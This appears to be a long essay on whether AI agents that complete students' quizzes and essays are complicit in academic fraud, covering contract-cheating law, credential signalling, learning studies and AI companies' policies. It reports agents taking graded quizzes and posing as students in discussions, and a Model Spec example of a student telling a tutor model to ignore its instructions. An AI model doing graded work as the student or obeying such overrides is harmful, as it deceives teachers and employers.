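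Complicity is a reason against helping, but it can be outweighed. Lepora and Goodin's main example is humanitarian aid in refugee camps that killers controlled, where aid workers could be complicit in terrible things and still be right to stay. An agent that takes a student's quiz does much less good. It saves the student some hours, which matters most when the task is pointless, and the student can often save those hours honestly by dropping the course or asking for an exemption.

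### What a tutor, a secretary or a lawyer may do

People have long worked on behalf of others, and the limits on that work are fairly settled. A tutor may explain the material, set practice questions and criticise a draft, but should refuse to sit the exam for a client, and nobody would call that refusal interfering. Where exam rules allow a scribe, a secretary may type the answers that a student with a broken wrist dictates, but may not choose them.

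The lawyer is the most instructive of the three because speaking for someone else is most of the job. This misleads nobody, since the court knows the lawyer represents a client. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* let a lawyer discuss the legal consequences of a plan with a client but forbid assisting in conduct the lawyer knows is fraudulent. They also forbid knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person while representing a client. Under American agency law more generally, an agent who wrongs a third party remains liable even when following the principal's instructions (American Law Institute, *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, 2006).

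An AI assistant differs from a human tutor in two ways that could weaken the comparison. A tutor who refuses may be protecting their own conscience or career, and software has no career and perhaps no conscience. This matters little, because the argument rests on what the tutor owes to the people who will rely on the exam result. The more serious difference is scale. A tutor who wrongly refuses inconveniences one client, who can explain the misunderstanding or find another tutor, but an AI company that sets a bad rule applies it to millions of people at once. The analogy supports a duty to refuse in clear cases, but a company has to be more careful than a tutor in deciding which requests to refuse.

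### Explaining, drafting and submitting

An assistant that explains how to find the current through a resistor makes no false statement to anyone, and the student may then be able to do the next problem. An assistant that drafts an essay also makes no statement to the issuer. The student still has to decide to hand it in, and *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, describes how the law usually treats such a free and informed decision as breaking the causal chain from an earlier person's act to the harm. When an agent both drafts and submits the essay, the student makes no decision between the two steps unless the product stops to ask for approval.

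Suppose, though, that a student asks a chatbot for the same essay and pastes it into Canvas. The teacher receives the same words, and an employer who later reads the transcript is misled just as much. Anyone who cares only about the effect on the people who rely on the work or the grade should see no difference between the cases.

I think that objection is mostly right about outcomes, but two differences survive it.

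A request for an essay on *Hamlet* could come from a teacher who wants a sample or an adult reading for pleasure, but an assignment page open in a student's account leaves much less doubt that the work is for a class. In the MLA Newsletter's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Anna Mills says it is worse for an agent to complete an assignment directly than for a student to copy and paste an essay, because the student who pastes has at least seen the task.

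Both differences shrink when the user makes their intent clear. If someone writes "do this problem set so I can hand it in as mine", an assistant that supplies the answers for the user to paste is only a little less involved in the cheating than one that also submits them. The same is true of an agent that selects every answer in a quiz and asks the student to press "submit". A sensible rule therefore has to cover choosing the answers and composing the text. Who submits the work matters much less.

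### What Anna Mills asks of AI companies

Mills, the best-known advocate of refusal, does not oppose AI. 404 Media describes her as a frequent user of Claude. She ended her October 2025 essay on agents with a note that Claude's feedback had given her two ideas but that she had used no AI-generated text. She told 404 Media that using a product like Einstein is cheating and academic fraud.

Mills wants AI companies to treat academic fraud by agents as they treat hacking, which their assistants already refuse to help with. Her proposed rule covers only work that an agent completes inside a student account, so a student could still ask a chatbot about photosynthesis, and an agent could still open the week's reading. She would also accept labels that let websites recognise agents and block them.

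Her list of four platforms omits Coursera and most workplace training, and the rule could also cover a practice quiz that earns no marks, since that looks like "work" too. How much this matters depends on how a company builds the rule. Fixed code that checks the web address would behave predictably but would block the practice quiz. An instruction to the model could consider the points shown on the page but would be less consistent. Some educators told The Verge that agents occasionally refused academic assignments, but inconsistently.

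Mills admits that after months of asking around she still wasn't sure what was technically possible, and that students will find ways to cheat whatever companies do. But she objects to companies that "make academic fraud easy and cheap" and leave teachers to deal with the consequences. The Modern Language Association's task force, on which she sits, found in a May 2025 survey that 90% of respondents wanted it to promote public awareness of the value of human reading and writing. That is broad support for the concern behind her proposal, but it isn't evidence that 90% would back the guardrail, which the question wasn't about.

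### Contract-cheating law as a precedent

English law already holds people responsible for doing students' work commercially. The *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* makes it an offence to complete, in the course of business, all or part of an assignment or exam that a student is required to do personally. The Act covers students at universities, colleges and sixth forms, along with private candidates above compulsory school age who enter for regulated qualifications. The penalty is a fine, and directors can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or allowed it through neglect. Students commit no offence merely by using the service.

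The English definition doesn't require a human to do the work, so a company selling Silent Student to undergraduates in England would probably fall within it. The company's claim that students are responsible wouldn't help. A provider has a defence if it didn't know, and couldn't with reasonable diligence have known, that the student had to do the work personally, but a standard contract term to that effect is not enough on its own.

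A general-purpose agent is a harder case. Its maker acts in the course of business even when the product is free, and Parliament didn't limit the offence to companies that specialise in coursework. The maker could reply that it provides a browser, and that the user turns it into a "service of completing" an assignment. The diligence defence would then be important. A company can plausibly say it couldn't have known why someone asked for 500 words on Hamlet, but it would struggle to say so about a scored quiz its software had just read. No English court appears to have ruled on the point.

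The Act is also stricter than the moral argument about drafts. Giving a student material prepared for the assignment counts as completing it, even if the student pastes it in. According to the government's explanatory notes (*Part 4*), tutoring, proof-reading and ordinary teaching fall outside the offence because the work generally remains the student's own.

Advertising is a separate offence in England, even when the advertisement is not aimed only at students. A person commits it by arranging an advertisement that presents them as available or competent to do the work. An advertisement telling students that a browser can take their quizzes comes close to this wording, so a general-purpose company may face more legal risk from its marketing than from its product.

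Australia went further with the Parliament of Australia's *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Act* (2020). The amended law covers providing work to students, or undertaking it for them, when it forms a substantial part of a task they must do personally. Doing this for profit is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and doing it for free still carries a civil penalty, so an AI agent isn't exempt just because it charges nothing. Advertising such a service is also an offence, and the regulator, TEQSA, can ask a court to order internet providers to block a website. According to TEQSA's *Prohibiting Commercial Academic Cheating Services Bill (2019)* (2022), the law also applies to providers outside Australia, with fines of up to A$110,000. A court can multiply that by five for a company.

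IPEd's *Deterring academic cheating services* recounts editors' worries that the draft bill would catch legitimate help. The first case concerned something closer to contract cheating. The homework-help company Chegg let paying subscribers submit questions, and outside experts wrote out the answers by hand, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site. In March 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) declared that Chegg had broken the civil provision in its dealings with students at Monash University in 2021 and 2022. The court found three breaches and ordered A$500,000 in penalties and A$150,000 in costs, according to TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*.

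Chegg was held liable for three breaches even though its service had legitimate uses. That should worry the maker of a general-purpose agent, whose software could "undertake" an Australian student's quiz in the ordinary sense of the word. But Chegg paid people to answer particular questions, and a court might see an AI company as further removed from each answer. Enforcement was also slow, with the penalty coming almost four years after the last breach.

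In the United States, state law governs this subject, and much of it was written with term-paper mills in mind. New York's Education Law forbids preparing or selling written assignments for money when the seller knows or has reason to believe that a student will submit them. California's Education Code has a similar ban and relies on injunctions, while the Texas Penal Code makes the trade a minor crime. These laws target sellers and fit an essay-writing subscription service quite well. But the maker of a general assistant could dispute that it had reason to know about a particular essay, and clicks on a multiple-choice quiz may not count as written material. Massachusetts comes closer to covering quizzes, because its statute also punishes anyone who takes an examination for another person. A court would have to decide whether "anyone" includes a company whose software takes the exam.

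These laws are good evidence that the student's consent doesn't excuse the provider, since legislators in several places reached that conclusion before agents existed. But the English and Australian Acts don't cover most workplace training, and they do little for schoolchildren below sixth-form age.

### False refusals, lectures and suspicion

Refusing graded work is sometimes a mistake, because some courses allow agents and some users have other good reasons. Mills was testing her own Canvas account when Comet took its quizzes, and the physics teacher who had an agent take his exam was checking how vulnerable his course was. Nobody seems to have measured how often a rule like Mills's would stop such users, which is an important gap in the case for it.

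The harm done by a mistaken refusal depends on what the user loses. Let *p* be the probability that a request would produce a false submission, *H* the harm of going along with it and *R* the harm of refusing an honest user. Refusing does less harm on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which means when *p* is above *R*/(*R* + *H*). If a false submission is three times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the threshold is 25%. A request to take a scored quiz in a student account is surely above that, and a user who is wrongly refused can usually just take the quiz. A request in an ordinary chat to explain photosynthesis is probably far below it, and refusing would also do more harm, because the user would lose an explanation.

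Users also dislike software that lectures them, but the argument from deception gives no reason to lecture, because it is about other people's reliance on the grade rather than the student's laziness. It is enough for the assistant to say in one sentence that it won't answer graded questions and then offer to go over the material. Declining also doesn't make an AI company an enforcer of university rules. A lawyer who won't forge a signature isn't enforcing the law against forgery, and an assistant that declines a quiz doesn't have to report anyone.

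The worry that refusals treat students as suspects is more serious, because students already face a good deal of suspicion. A student quoted by Fortune (2025) wondered whether using ChatGPT to summarise a reading or form an outline was cheating, and students said they avoided asking their teachers because admitting to any use of AI could mark them out as cheats. American universities have been turning away from AI detectors, according to the headline of AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). Detectors are used to single out particular students after the event and can be wrong, whereas an assistant that declines whenever the page shows a scored quiz treats every user the same way. The objection does succeed against an assistant that questions users about their motives whenever a request sounds like homework. To avoid this, a company should have its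 assistant act on what the page shows and otherwise help.

### Helping up to the graded step

Under the most defensible version of this view, an assistant would refuse very little. It could collect the week's deadlines, open the lecture, explain the part the student didn't follow and write practice questions on the same topic. It could mark the practice answers and, where the course allows it, compare the student's own draft with the grading criteria. It would leave the scored quiz to the student, then go through the mistakes once the marks were in. OpenAI already offers a similar study mode in chat that doesn't provide answers, though students choose whether to turn it on.

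It is harder to decide when an assistant should review a student's work. If it checks each answer in a multiple-choice quiz before submission, the student can change answers until the assistant approves, and the mark becomes a poor measure of what the student knew. The assistant should therefore give feedback on a graded quiz only after submission. Essays are less clear-cut because teachers have long let students show drafts to other people. A student who is told that an argument is weak still has to fix it, but an assistant that supplies the corrected paragraph is writing part of the essay.

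Even an assistant that reliably declines graded work may not be good for learning. In the randomised trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, access to an AI tutor lowered students' final grades, although the tutor didn't do their work for them. Declining graded work keeps the assistant from misrepresenting who did it, but whether students learn more depends on how the assistant teaches.

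## What credentials earned by agents cost other people and the learner

An assistant that refuses graded work will sometimes refuse an honest user, so the case for refusing depends on how much harm false credentials do. That harm depends partly on what a credential is for, which economists have disagreed about for half a century.

### Signals and skills

Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how a degree could be informative even if the courses taught nothing, as long as earning it takes less effort, time or money for more able people. Only they will then find it worth getting.

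Spence's example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit of value for an employer and the other producing 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so getting the education raises anyone's pay by 1. The education costs a less productive worker *y*, which is more than the raise if *y* is above 1, and a more productive worker *y*/2, which is less than the raise if *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups.

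An agent removes the difference in cost between the two groups. If it can complete a unit of education for less than ½, workers in both groups will use it at the same cost, and no value of *y* will separate them. A university can't restore the difference by setting more work, because the extra work also costs everyone the same. Conscience and fear of punishment will still stop some students, but that depends on how honest and cautious they are, which employers can't tell from the certificate either.

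The main alternative to Spence's account is human capital theory, which Gary Becker set out in *Human Capital* (1964). It holds that graduates earn more because their courses taught them useful skills. Both accounts can be true at once, since a nursing degree teaches pharmacology and also shows that its holder could learn it.

Bryan Caplan argues in *The Case Against Education* (2018) that signalling accounts for about 80% of what education adds to people's earnings. He says most students never use most of what they study and soon forget it. Completing the final year of a degree also raises earnings much more than completing each earlier year, although students presumably don't learn far more in that year. Caplan infers that employers pay for evidence that a graduate is clever, hard-working and willing to conform.

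His 80% is a high estimate. People who drop out just before graduating may be ill or less persistent, which would produce a jump in earnings at graduation even if the diploma itself carried no information. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell tried to remove that problem in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014) by comparing American pupils who narrowly passed their last school exit exam with pupils who narrowly failed it. They found little difference in later earnings. A university degree may well be a stronger signal than a high school diploma, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers pay mostly for the credential itself.

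Credentials earned by agents harm other people whether Caplan or Becker is right. If Caplan is right, nearly all of a degree's value is the information it gives about the graduate, so a student who skips a course misses little, but false degrees can destroy nearly all of that value. If Becker is right, an employer hires someone without the skills, and the student has to manage without them.

An admirer of Caplan might welcome agents. Signalling is partly an arms race, and if agents led employers to stop trusting degrees, young people could skip years of study that would teach them little. Any saving would depend on what employers used instead. One three-hour supervised exam would be much cheaper than a degree, but a separate round of tests at every company might not be.

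### What honest holders lose

Suppose that 60% of the candidates for a certificate are competent, and that 90% of the competent candidates and 20% of the others pass. Competent people who pass then make up 54% of all candidates, and incompetent people who pass make up 8%. So 87% of certificate holders (0.54/0.62) are competent.

Now suppose half of the incompetent candidates, or 20% of all candidates, use an agent that always passes. The other half still pass one time in five, which adds 4%. The share of candidates with a certificate rises to 78%, and the probability that a holder is competent falls to 0.54/0.78, or 69%. The honest holders are as competent as before, but an employer who picks a holder at random is now more than twice as likely to get someone incompetent.

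The chance that a person without the certificate is competent rises from 16% to 27%, because fewer incompetent people are left in that group. The difference in competence rates between people with and without the certificate shrinks from 71 percentage points to 42. If every candidate used the agent, everyone would pass and the certificate would carry no information.

Honest holders bear part of this loss in pay. If a competent worker is worth $50,000 a year to an employer and an incompetent one $30,000, an employer who can't tell them apart will offer a certificate holder about $47,400 in the first case and $43,800 in the second. Each honest holder loses about $3,600 a year because other people used agents. The employer can limit its own loss by lowering its offers once it knows that agents are common, but it overpays until then.

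Employers can also test applicants themselves, as software companies have long done with coding interviews. Suppose a perfectly accurate test costs $1,000 per applicant. Before agents earned credentials, the test would have been worth buying only if a bad hire cost more than $7,750. With 31% of credential holders incompetent, it is worth buying if a bad hire costs more than $3,250. More employers will therefore test applicants, and honest graduates who could once show one certificate will have to prove the same skill to each company.

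Testing people directly isn't always possible. A patient, for example, can't test a nurse's knowledge. American employers who test applicants face some legal risk, because under *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) a test that disproportionately excludes a racial group has to be related to the job. Some employers will instead rely on a famous university's name or a friend's recommendation, which would hurt many online students because they are less likely to have either.

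The percentages and salaries are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many incompetent candidates use agents, which nobody knows. Nobody seems to have measured whether employers already discount online degrees for this reason, either.

### The Brown economics course

The best-known evidence that marks no longer reflect knowledge comes from Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown. The student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, reported it first in *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026). A gunman had killed two students and wounded nine at Brown in December 2025, and many students were still afraid to sit in a classroom. According to Gioino's *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (2026), Serrano therefore set a take-home midterm for the first time in 34 years there.

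The midterm was closed-book, with practically unlimited time, and Serrano made it harder than usual. The average mark of 96 was suspicious, and the answers were even more so. One question had a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT and dozens of students gave a convoluted proof by contradiction. Some students who often studied together handed in identical papers that had lost points on the same questions, so they seem to have also copied from each other.

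Serrano then moved the final into a classroom. Eighteen of the 86 students dropped the course and nine more skipped the exam, according to an Inside Higher Ed article excerpted in Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026). Twenty-two of those 27 had perfect midterm scores. The other 59 students averaged 48.6 on the three-hour final, or about 51 without the three who scored zero. Nineteen of the 59 failed. Only two came within 10% of their midterm score, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*.

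The 47-point fall is a poor measure of how much AI inflated midterm scores, because several other things could have lowered scores on the final. The final had a time limit, and finals usually cover more material. Students who had expected a take-home final may have stopped studying. Some were probably frightened, and two of the people wounded in December were enrolled in the course. The promise of take-home exams may also have attracted weaker students to the class, which was larger than usual. *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* (Pascual, 2026) reports that Serrano had never had more than 30 students before.

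None of this explains why a larger and probably weaker class did better than any before it on a harder midterm. Unlimited time and forbidden notes would both help, but neither would lead dozens of people to the same odd proof. Earlier midterms averaged between 65 and 80, and comparing this one with them gives a more cautious estimate of the inflation, between 16 and 31 points. Even that estimate includes the effects of extra time and of students helping each other.

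Nobody has established which students cheated. Serrano sent Brown his score data in May. After he went public, the university's academic code committee asked him for a separate complaint against each suspect, with copies of the exams. A Brown spokesperson said he had not provided the details needed to pursue the matter. The marks were wrong for the class as a whole, but an employer interviewing one of these students could not have known whether that student's mark was wrong.

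In this case the supervised exam prevented most of the harm to employers. Serrano voided the midterm and made the final count for 80% of the grade, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent when a Brown professor made*. In a fully online course with no supervised exam, the 96s would have gone on students' transcripts. Serrano told Gioino that if Brown keeps producing students who refuse to learn, employers will discover that "the Brown label is not what it used to be". This is only a prediction, but it follows from Spence's model.

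### Grades across whole universities

A single course that students may have chosen for its take-home exams will show a larger effect than a typical course. The studies of whole universities find much smaller effects.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared courses whose grades depend heavily on work that AI can do unseen with courses that rely on closed-book exams and live performance. It covered 138,386 students at a large American university from 2016 to 2025. If students were substituting AI for their own work, grades should have risen faster in the first group after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers found no robust rise of this kind, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 0.11 points on the four-point grade scale. The pandemic also changed grading and exams,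 which makes the comparison difficult, so they ran the analysis under two opposite assumptions about how long its effects lasted.

Two other studies did find a rise in grades. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues describe a study at an Israeli university, where average grades in exposed courses rose by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. The Decoder reports on a study of more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university, where the share of A grades in courses heavy on writing and programming rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The two results could be compatible. If the extra 13% of students would otherwise have had an A-minus, which is 0.3 grade points lower, the average would rise by about 0.04 grade points.

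Average grades are also a poor measure of AI's effect, because an instructor who gives an A to a fixed share of the class will report the same average whether or not everyone uses AI. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore checked whether grades in exposed courses had become less closely related to students' pre-university test scores, and found no detectable change. They also found that instructors have been shifting to assessments that are harder to do with AI, which may have protected the grades.

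Those test scores measure what students could do before they arrived. If able students still get better grades, employers who want to hire clever people can keep using grades as a signal of ability, in Spence's sense. The result is much weaker evidence that grades show someone learned the subject, because two equally clever students, one who learned statistics and one who handed the problem sets to ChatGPT, could have the same entry scores and the same grade. The data also end in autumn 2025, when agents that could complete whole courses had only just become widely available.

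### What the student fails to learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential experiment on how generative AI affects students' own ability. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without help.

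During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a program resembling ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same on the exam.

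Dolan (2026) explains in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a* that most pupils with GPT Base just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Some of the damage may therefore have come from pupils copying the model's mistakes, and current models make far fewer. The pupils with GPT Base also believed they had learned as much as the textbook group. This weakens the argument that students who hand over coursework knowingly accept learning less, because people can't weigh a loss they don't notice.

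*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county, where about 80% had started using AI by June 2025. Within six months of starting, pupils' homework scores rose by 18% and their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Over about two years, scores fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the university entrance exam, so experiments that last a few weeks could miss most of the harm.

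The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework implausibly fast and still scored well on it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about as well on exams. This fits the idea that the harm comes from skipping the work, and one would expect the same harm if agents did all of it.

Strömberg and colleagues didn't assign AI at random, however, and pupils reported when they had started using it from memory or from their app's registration date. A pupil who is losing interest in school might take up AI and do worse in exams for the same reason. The estimated fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The researchers explain that averaging over many subjects makes this figure look larger, and that it would be about half as big within a single subject.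 Even half would be a huge effect for homework help, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

College students also seem to be doing less of the work. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) studied ALEKS, an online maths program sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning the word problems fell by 26.9%. Grade 5 pupils showed no detectable change.

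The strongest evidence on the other side is from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. All of them then took a test without help. Students without access to AI averaged 56.3%, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the group with access was still 3.9 points ahead.

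Most students who used the AI in this trial asked it to explain things. About 9% had it do the work for them, and their gains faded. Only roughly 70% of the AI group used it at all, so that 9% is probably fewer than ten people, and the students chose how to use it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what happens when students have AI do their work. It does give good reason to think that ordinary students can learn more with an ordinary chatbot when the time is fixed and a test without AI follows immediately.

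In the Maryland trial by Liu and colleagues, access to an AI tutor lowered students' final grades. The students had a whole semester in which they could cut back on other studying. About 74% of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were about practice or preparing for tests. Explanations probably help students who still do the work, but may do harm if students use them as a substitute for it.

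None of these experiments gave students an agent that completed the course. A student who hands over everything loses whatever the course would have taught them. A three-credit course involves about 135 hours of study, by the usual American standard of about 45 hours of work per credit. A student who already knew the material loses little, but a beginner who skips introductory statistics misses most of what it teaches and starts the next course without that knowledge.

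### Nurses with bought diplomas

False credentials have reached nursing, where mistakes can kill. In January 2023, the US Department of Justice announced the results of Operation Nightingale, an investigation of three Florida nursing schools. People at the schools and recruiters who worked with them had sold more than 7,600 false diplomas and transcripts, typically for $10,000 to $15,000 each. The papers falsely certified that the buyers had completed courses and clinical training, and allowed them to sit the NCLEX, the supervised national exam that US nurses must pass to get a licence.

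About 2,400 of the buyers passed, just under a third. Usually, between 80% and 90% of US-trained candidates pass on their first attempt. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because some buyers may never have sat the exam and others took it several times. New York, where many of the buyers sought licences, doesn't limit the number of attempts.

The exam therefore kept out most of the buyers, but thousands of people who had skipped the training still passed. Candidates answer questions on a computer, and they can do well without ever having cared for a patient under supervision. When officials announced the charges, they said they knew of no harm to patients. That is only mildly reassuring, since hospitals can rarely trace an error to a gap in one nurse's education. Many of the buyers had reportedly already worked as nursing aides or practical nurses, which may have made them safer than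 complete beginners.

The Department of Veterans Affairs removed 89 nurses from patient care, and state boards searched their registers for graduates of the three schools. Some nurses who said they had really attended had to prove it, so the fraud harmed honest graduates beyond slightly lowering their pay.

Suppose that certificate holders in the earlier example must also pass a supervised exam, which again 90% of the competent and 20% of the others pass. Without agents, 97% of those who pass both are competent. When half of the incompetent candidates have used an agent to get the certificate, the figure is 91%. The exam more than makes up for the fall to 69%, but the share of incompetent people among the newly licensed still rises from about 3% to 9%. The calculation assumes that the exam and the coursework catch different people. If both test the same textbook knowledge, the exam makes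 the coursework largely redundant. The exam can't replace coursework that covers skills the exam doesn't test.

A nursing student who uses an agent is better off than the people who bought diplomas in Florida, because the student still has to attend hospital placements in person. But the agent can complete the online pharmacology course, and it costs only a monthly subscription, while the diplomas cost as much as a used car.

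### Which false credentials do most harm

False credentials do most harm when an error could injure someone, when that person can't test the holder's knowledge, and when there is no supervised exam between the coursework and the job. The possible injuries are greatest in licensed professions, where patients, airline passengers and people who live below a dam haven't agreed to any risk and can't check anyone's knowledge. Safeguards are weakest for online training with no later check, such as some renewal courses for nurses and workplace modules on fire or machinery. A false record of a six-hour safety course could therefore easily do more harm than a false history degree.

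Places are limited, so someone who cheats on a language or admissions test and gets past the supervision can take a place from an honest applicant, who will never learn why. The person who cheated may then be unable to follow the lectures.

Fully online degrees with no supervised exams probably cause the largest total financial loss because so many people hold them, though each case is usually less serious. An employer notices within months that a new accountant can't reconcile two ledgers, and can train or dismiss them. Honest graduates have no such remedy for the lower value of their degrees.

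A single false grade in a mostly supervised degree mainly affects classmates. A student told The Brown Daily Herald that 30% or 40% of the class gets an A in many Brown economics courses. If a class of 100 has 35 As and 20 go to students whose agents did the work, the other 80 students compete for the remaining 15. A false grade is worse in drug dosage than in film studies, even on the same transcript.

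Short online certificates do little damage as long as employers treat them as evidence of an afternoon's interest.

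## What AI companies' rules say and what their products do

In their usage policies, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid users to cheat on coursework, and Google and Perplexity forbid some of the deception that such cheating involves. Whether a product complies with a request depends mainly on how the company trained the model and what instructions and filters it added. A company can therefore ban a use and still sell a product that does it on request.

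### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit using the company's services for "academic dishonesty". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on schoolwork. Perplexity's policy dates from 8 July 2025, the day before the company launched its Comet browser. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to the policy by late October 2026.

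| Company | Date of the text | Closest rule on coursework | Rule on posing as a person | Rule on agents or high-stakes uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In force from 20 November 2026 | No academic dishonesty | No impersonation or deceit | A human must review high-stakes actions in education, including submissions |
| Anthropic | Includes changes in force from 12 November 2026 | No AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution | No impersonation, and no convincing people that an AI is human | Users answer for what their agents do in browsers |
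| Google | Last modified 17 December 2024 | No claiming, in order to deceive, that only a human made AI content | No undisclosed impersonation in order to deceive | A human must supervise harmful automated decisions in high-risk fields, with education not among the examples |
| Perplexity, from ConductAtlas | 8 July 2025 | No presenting AI content as solely human-made | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless it is obvious | No automated decisions that materially affect individuals |

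The entry on Perplexity's coursework rule comes from an AI-generated ConductAtlas summary that no person checked. The other two Perplexity entries come from the policy's text.

OpenAI prohibits academic dishonesty but doesn't define it, so what counts depends on the course. A student who has an agent take a quiz breaks the rule unless the teacher allows it. Leaving the definition to each course is a reasonable way to write one rule for users at thousands of universities.

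Read literally, Anthropic's clause requires either permission or attribution, so a student who credits Claude in a course that bans AI would break the course's rule but perhaps not Anthropic's. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, since "proper" attribution presumably means whatever the reader of the work requires. Under an older Anthropic policy, users could not "plagiarize or engage in other forms of academic dishonesty". The current clause also covers work such as consultants' reports and journal articles, but it no longer mentions cheating.

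Anthropic also prohibits users from getting around other platforms' terms, so a student who uses Claude on a course platform that bans automated access breaks Anthropic's rules too, even if the teacher allows AI. Users also may not misrepresent professional credentials, which arguably covers a nurse who has an agent pass a licence-renewal course and then reports having completed it.

In November 2026, OpenAI changed its rule on high-stakes uses. The earlier rule required human review of automated high-stakes "decisions" in areas such as education (OpenAI, 2025). The word "decisions" suggests something like a university choosing whom to admit. The new text covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect a person's interests, which could include an agent handing in a student's final exam but probably not a five-point quiz. OpenAI's *November 2026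 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as a clarification.

Human review protects people from an agent's mistakes but does little to prevent cheating. A student who reads and approves an agent's essay before submitting it still breaks the ban on academic dishonesty. If the homework service Silent Student ran on an OpenAI model, the essays its users approve could satisfy the review rule while violating that ban.

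Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses mostly protect students from institutions' use of AI. A qualified person must review any use of Claude to rank applicants, to decide that a student has committed misconduct, or to grade an exam (other than a multiple-choice one) that determines graduation or a licence. The student must also be told that AI played a part. The requirements do not cover agents that take exams for students.

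Suppose a student has an agent take the quizzes, write the final paper and join the class discussion in an online ethics course. The discussion posts raise the most problems, because classmates will think they are talking to the student. The paper breaks OpenAI's rule, and Google's too if the student presents it as entirely their own. Google's rule on human-made content hardly fits a multiple-choice quiz, since the agent only selects answers. Only Google's general ban on "deceptive actions" would cover the quiz.

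The companies mainly enforce these rules through the user's account. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the user's contract, and Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a breach, or slow or suspend their access. OpenAI can withdraw access, and users can appeal. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes both automated systems and human review.

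OpenAI's rules also apply to developers who build products on its models. In November 2022, according to the policy's changelog, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and switched to automated and manual monitoring. A coursework app can therefore launch before anyone at OpenAI has looked at it.

### What companies tell their models

Companies' behaviour documents set out their aims for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Guo and Wolfe (2026), who published tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it, describe it as a "north star". The models follow it imperfectly, so a sentence in the Model Spec is not evidence that ChatGPT behaves that way.

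In a homework example from the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, a developer has set the model up as a tutor that gives hints instead of answers, and a student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The recommended response is to keep giving hints, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. The response would be the same if the homework earned no marks. When a student uses an ordinary chat or browser, no developer has told the model to withhold answers.

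OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave three goals: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm to users or others, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. These goals don't settle whether an agent should take a quiz for a user. Doing so gives the user what they asked for, and one quiz usually does little harm to others. But OpenAI has a reputational reason to care, because many small harms can add up to a scandal.

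On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation and treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what they value. A student's instruction to take a quiz is clear, but honesty counts against submitting the answers as the student's own. OpenAI wants its models to use judgement where instructions don't settle what to do. That could lead to sensible refusals, but it also makes ChatGPT's behaviour hard to predict from the text.

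In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not deceiving third parties on behalf of the person it works for. It also says Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with. An agent that poses as the student in a class discussion violates both standards.

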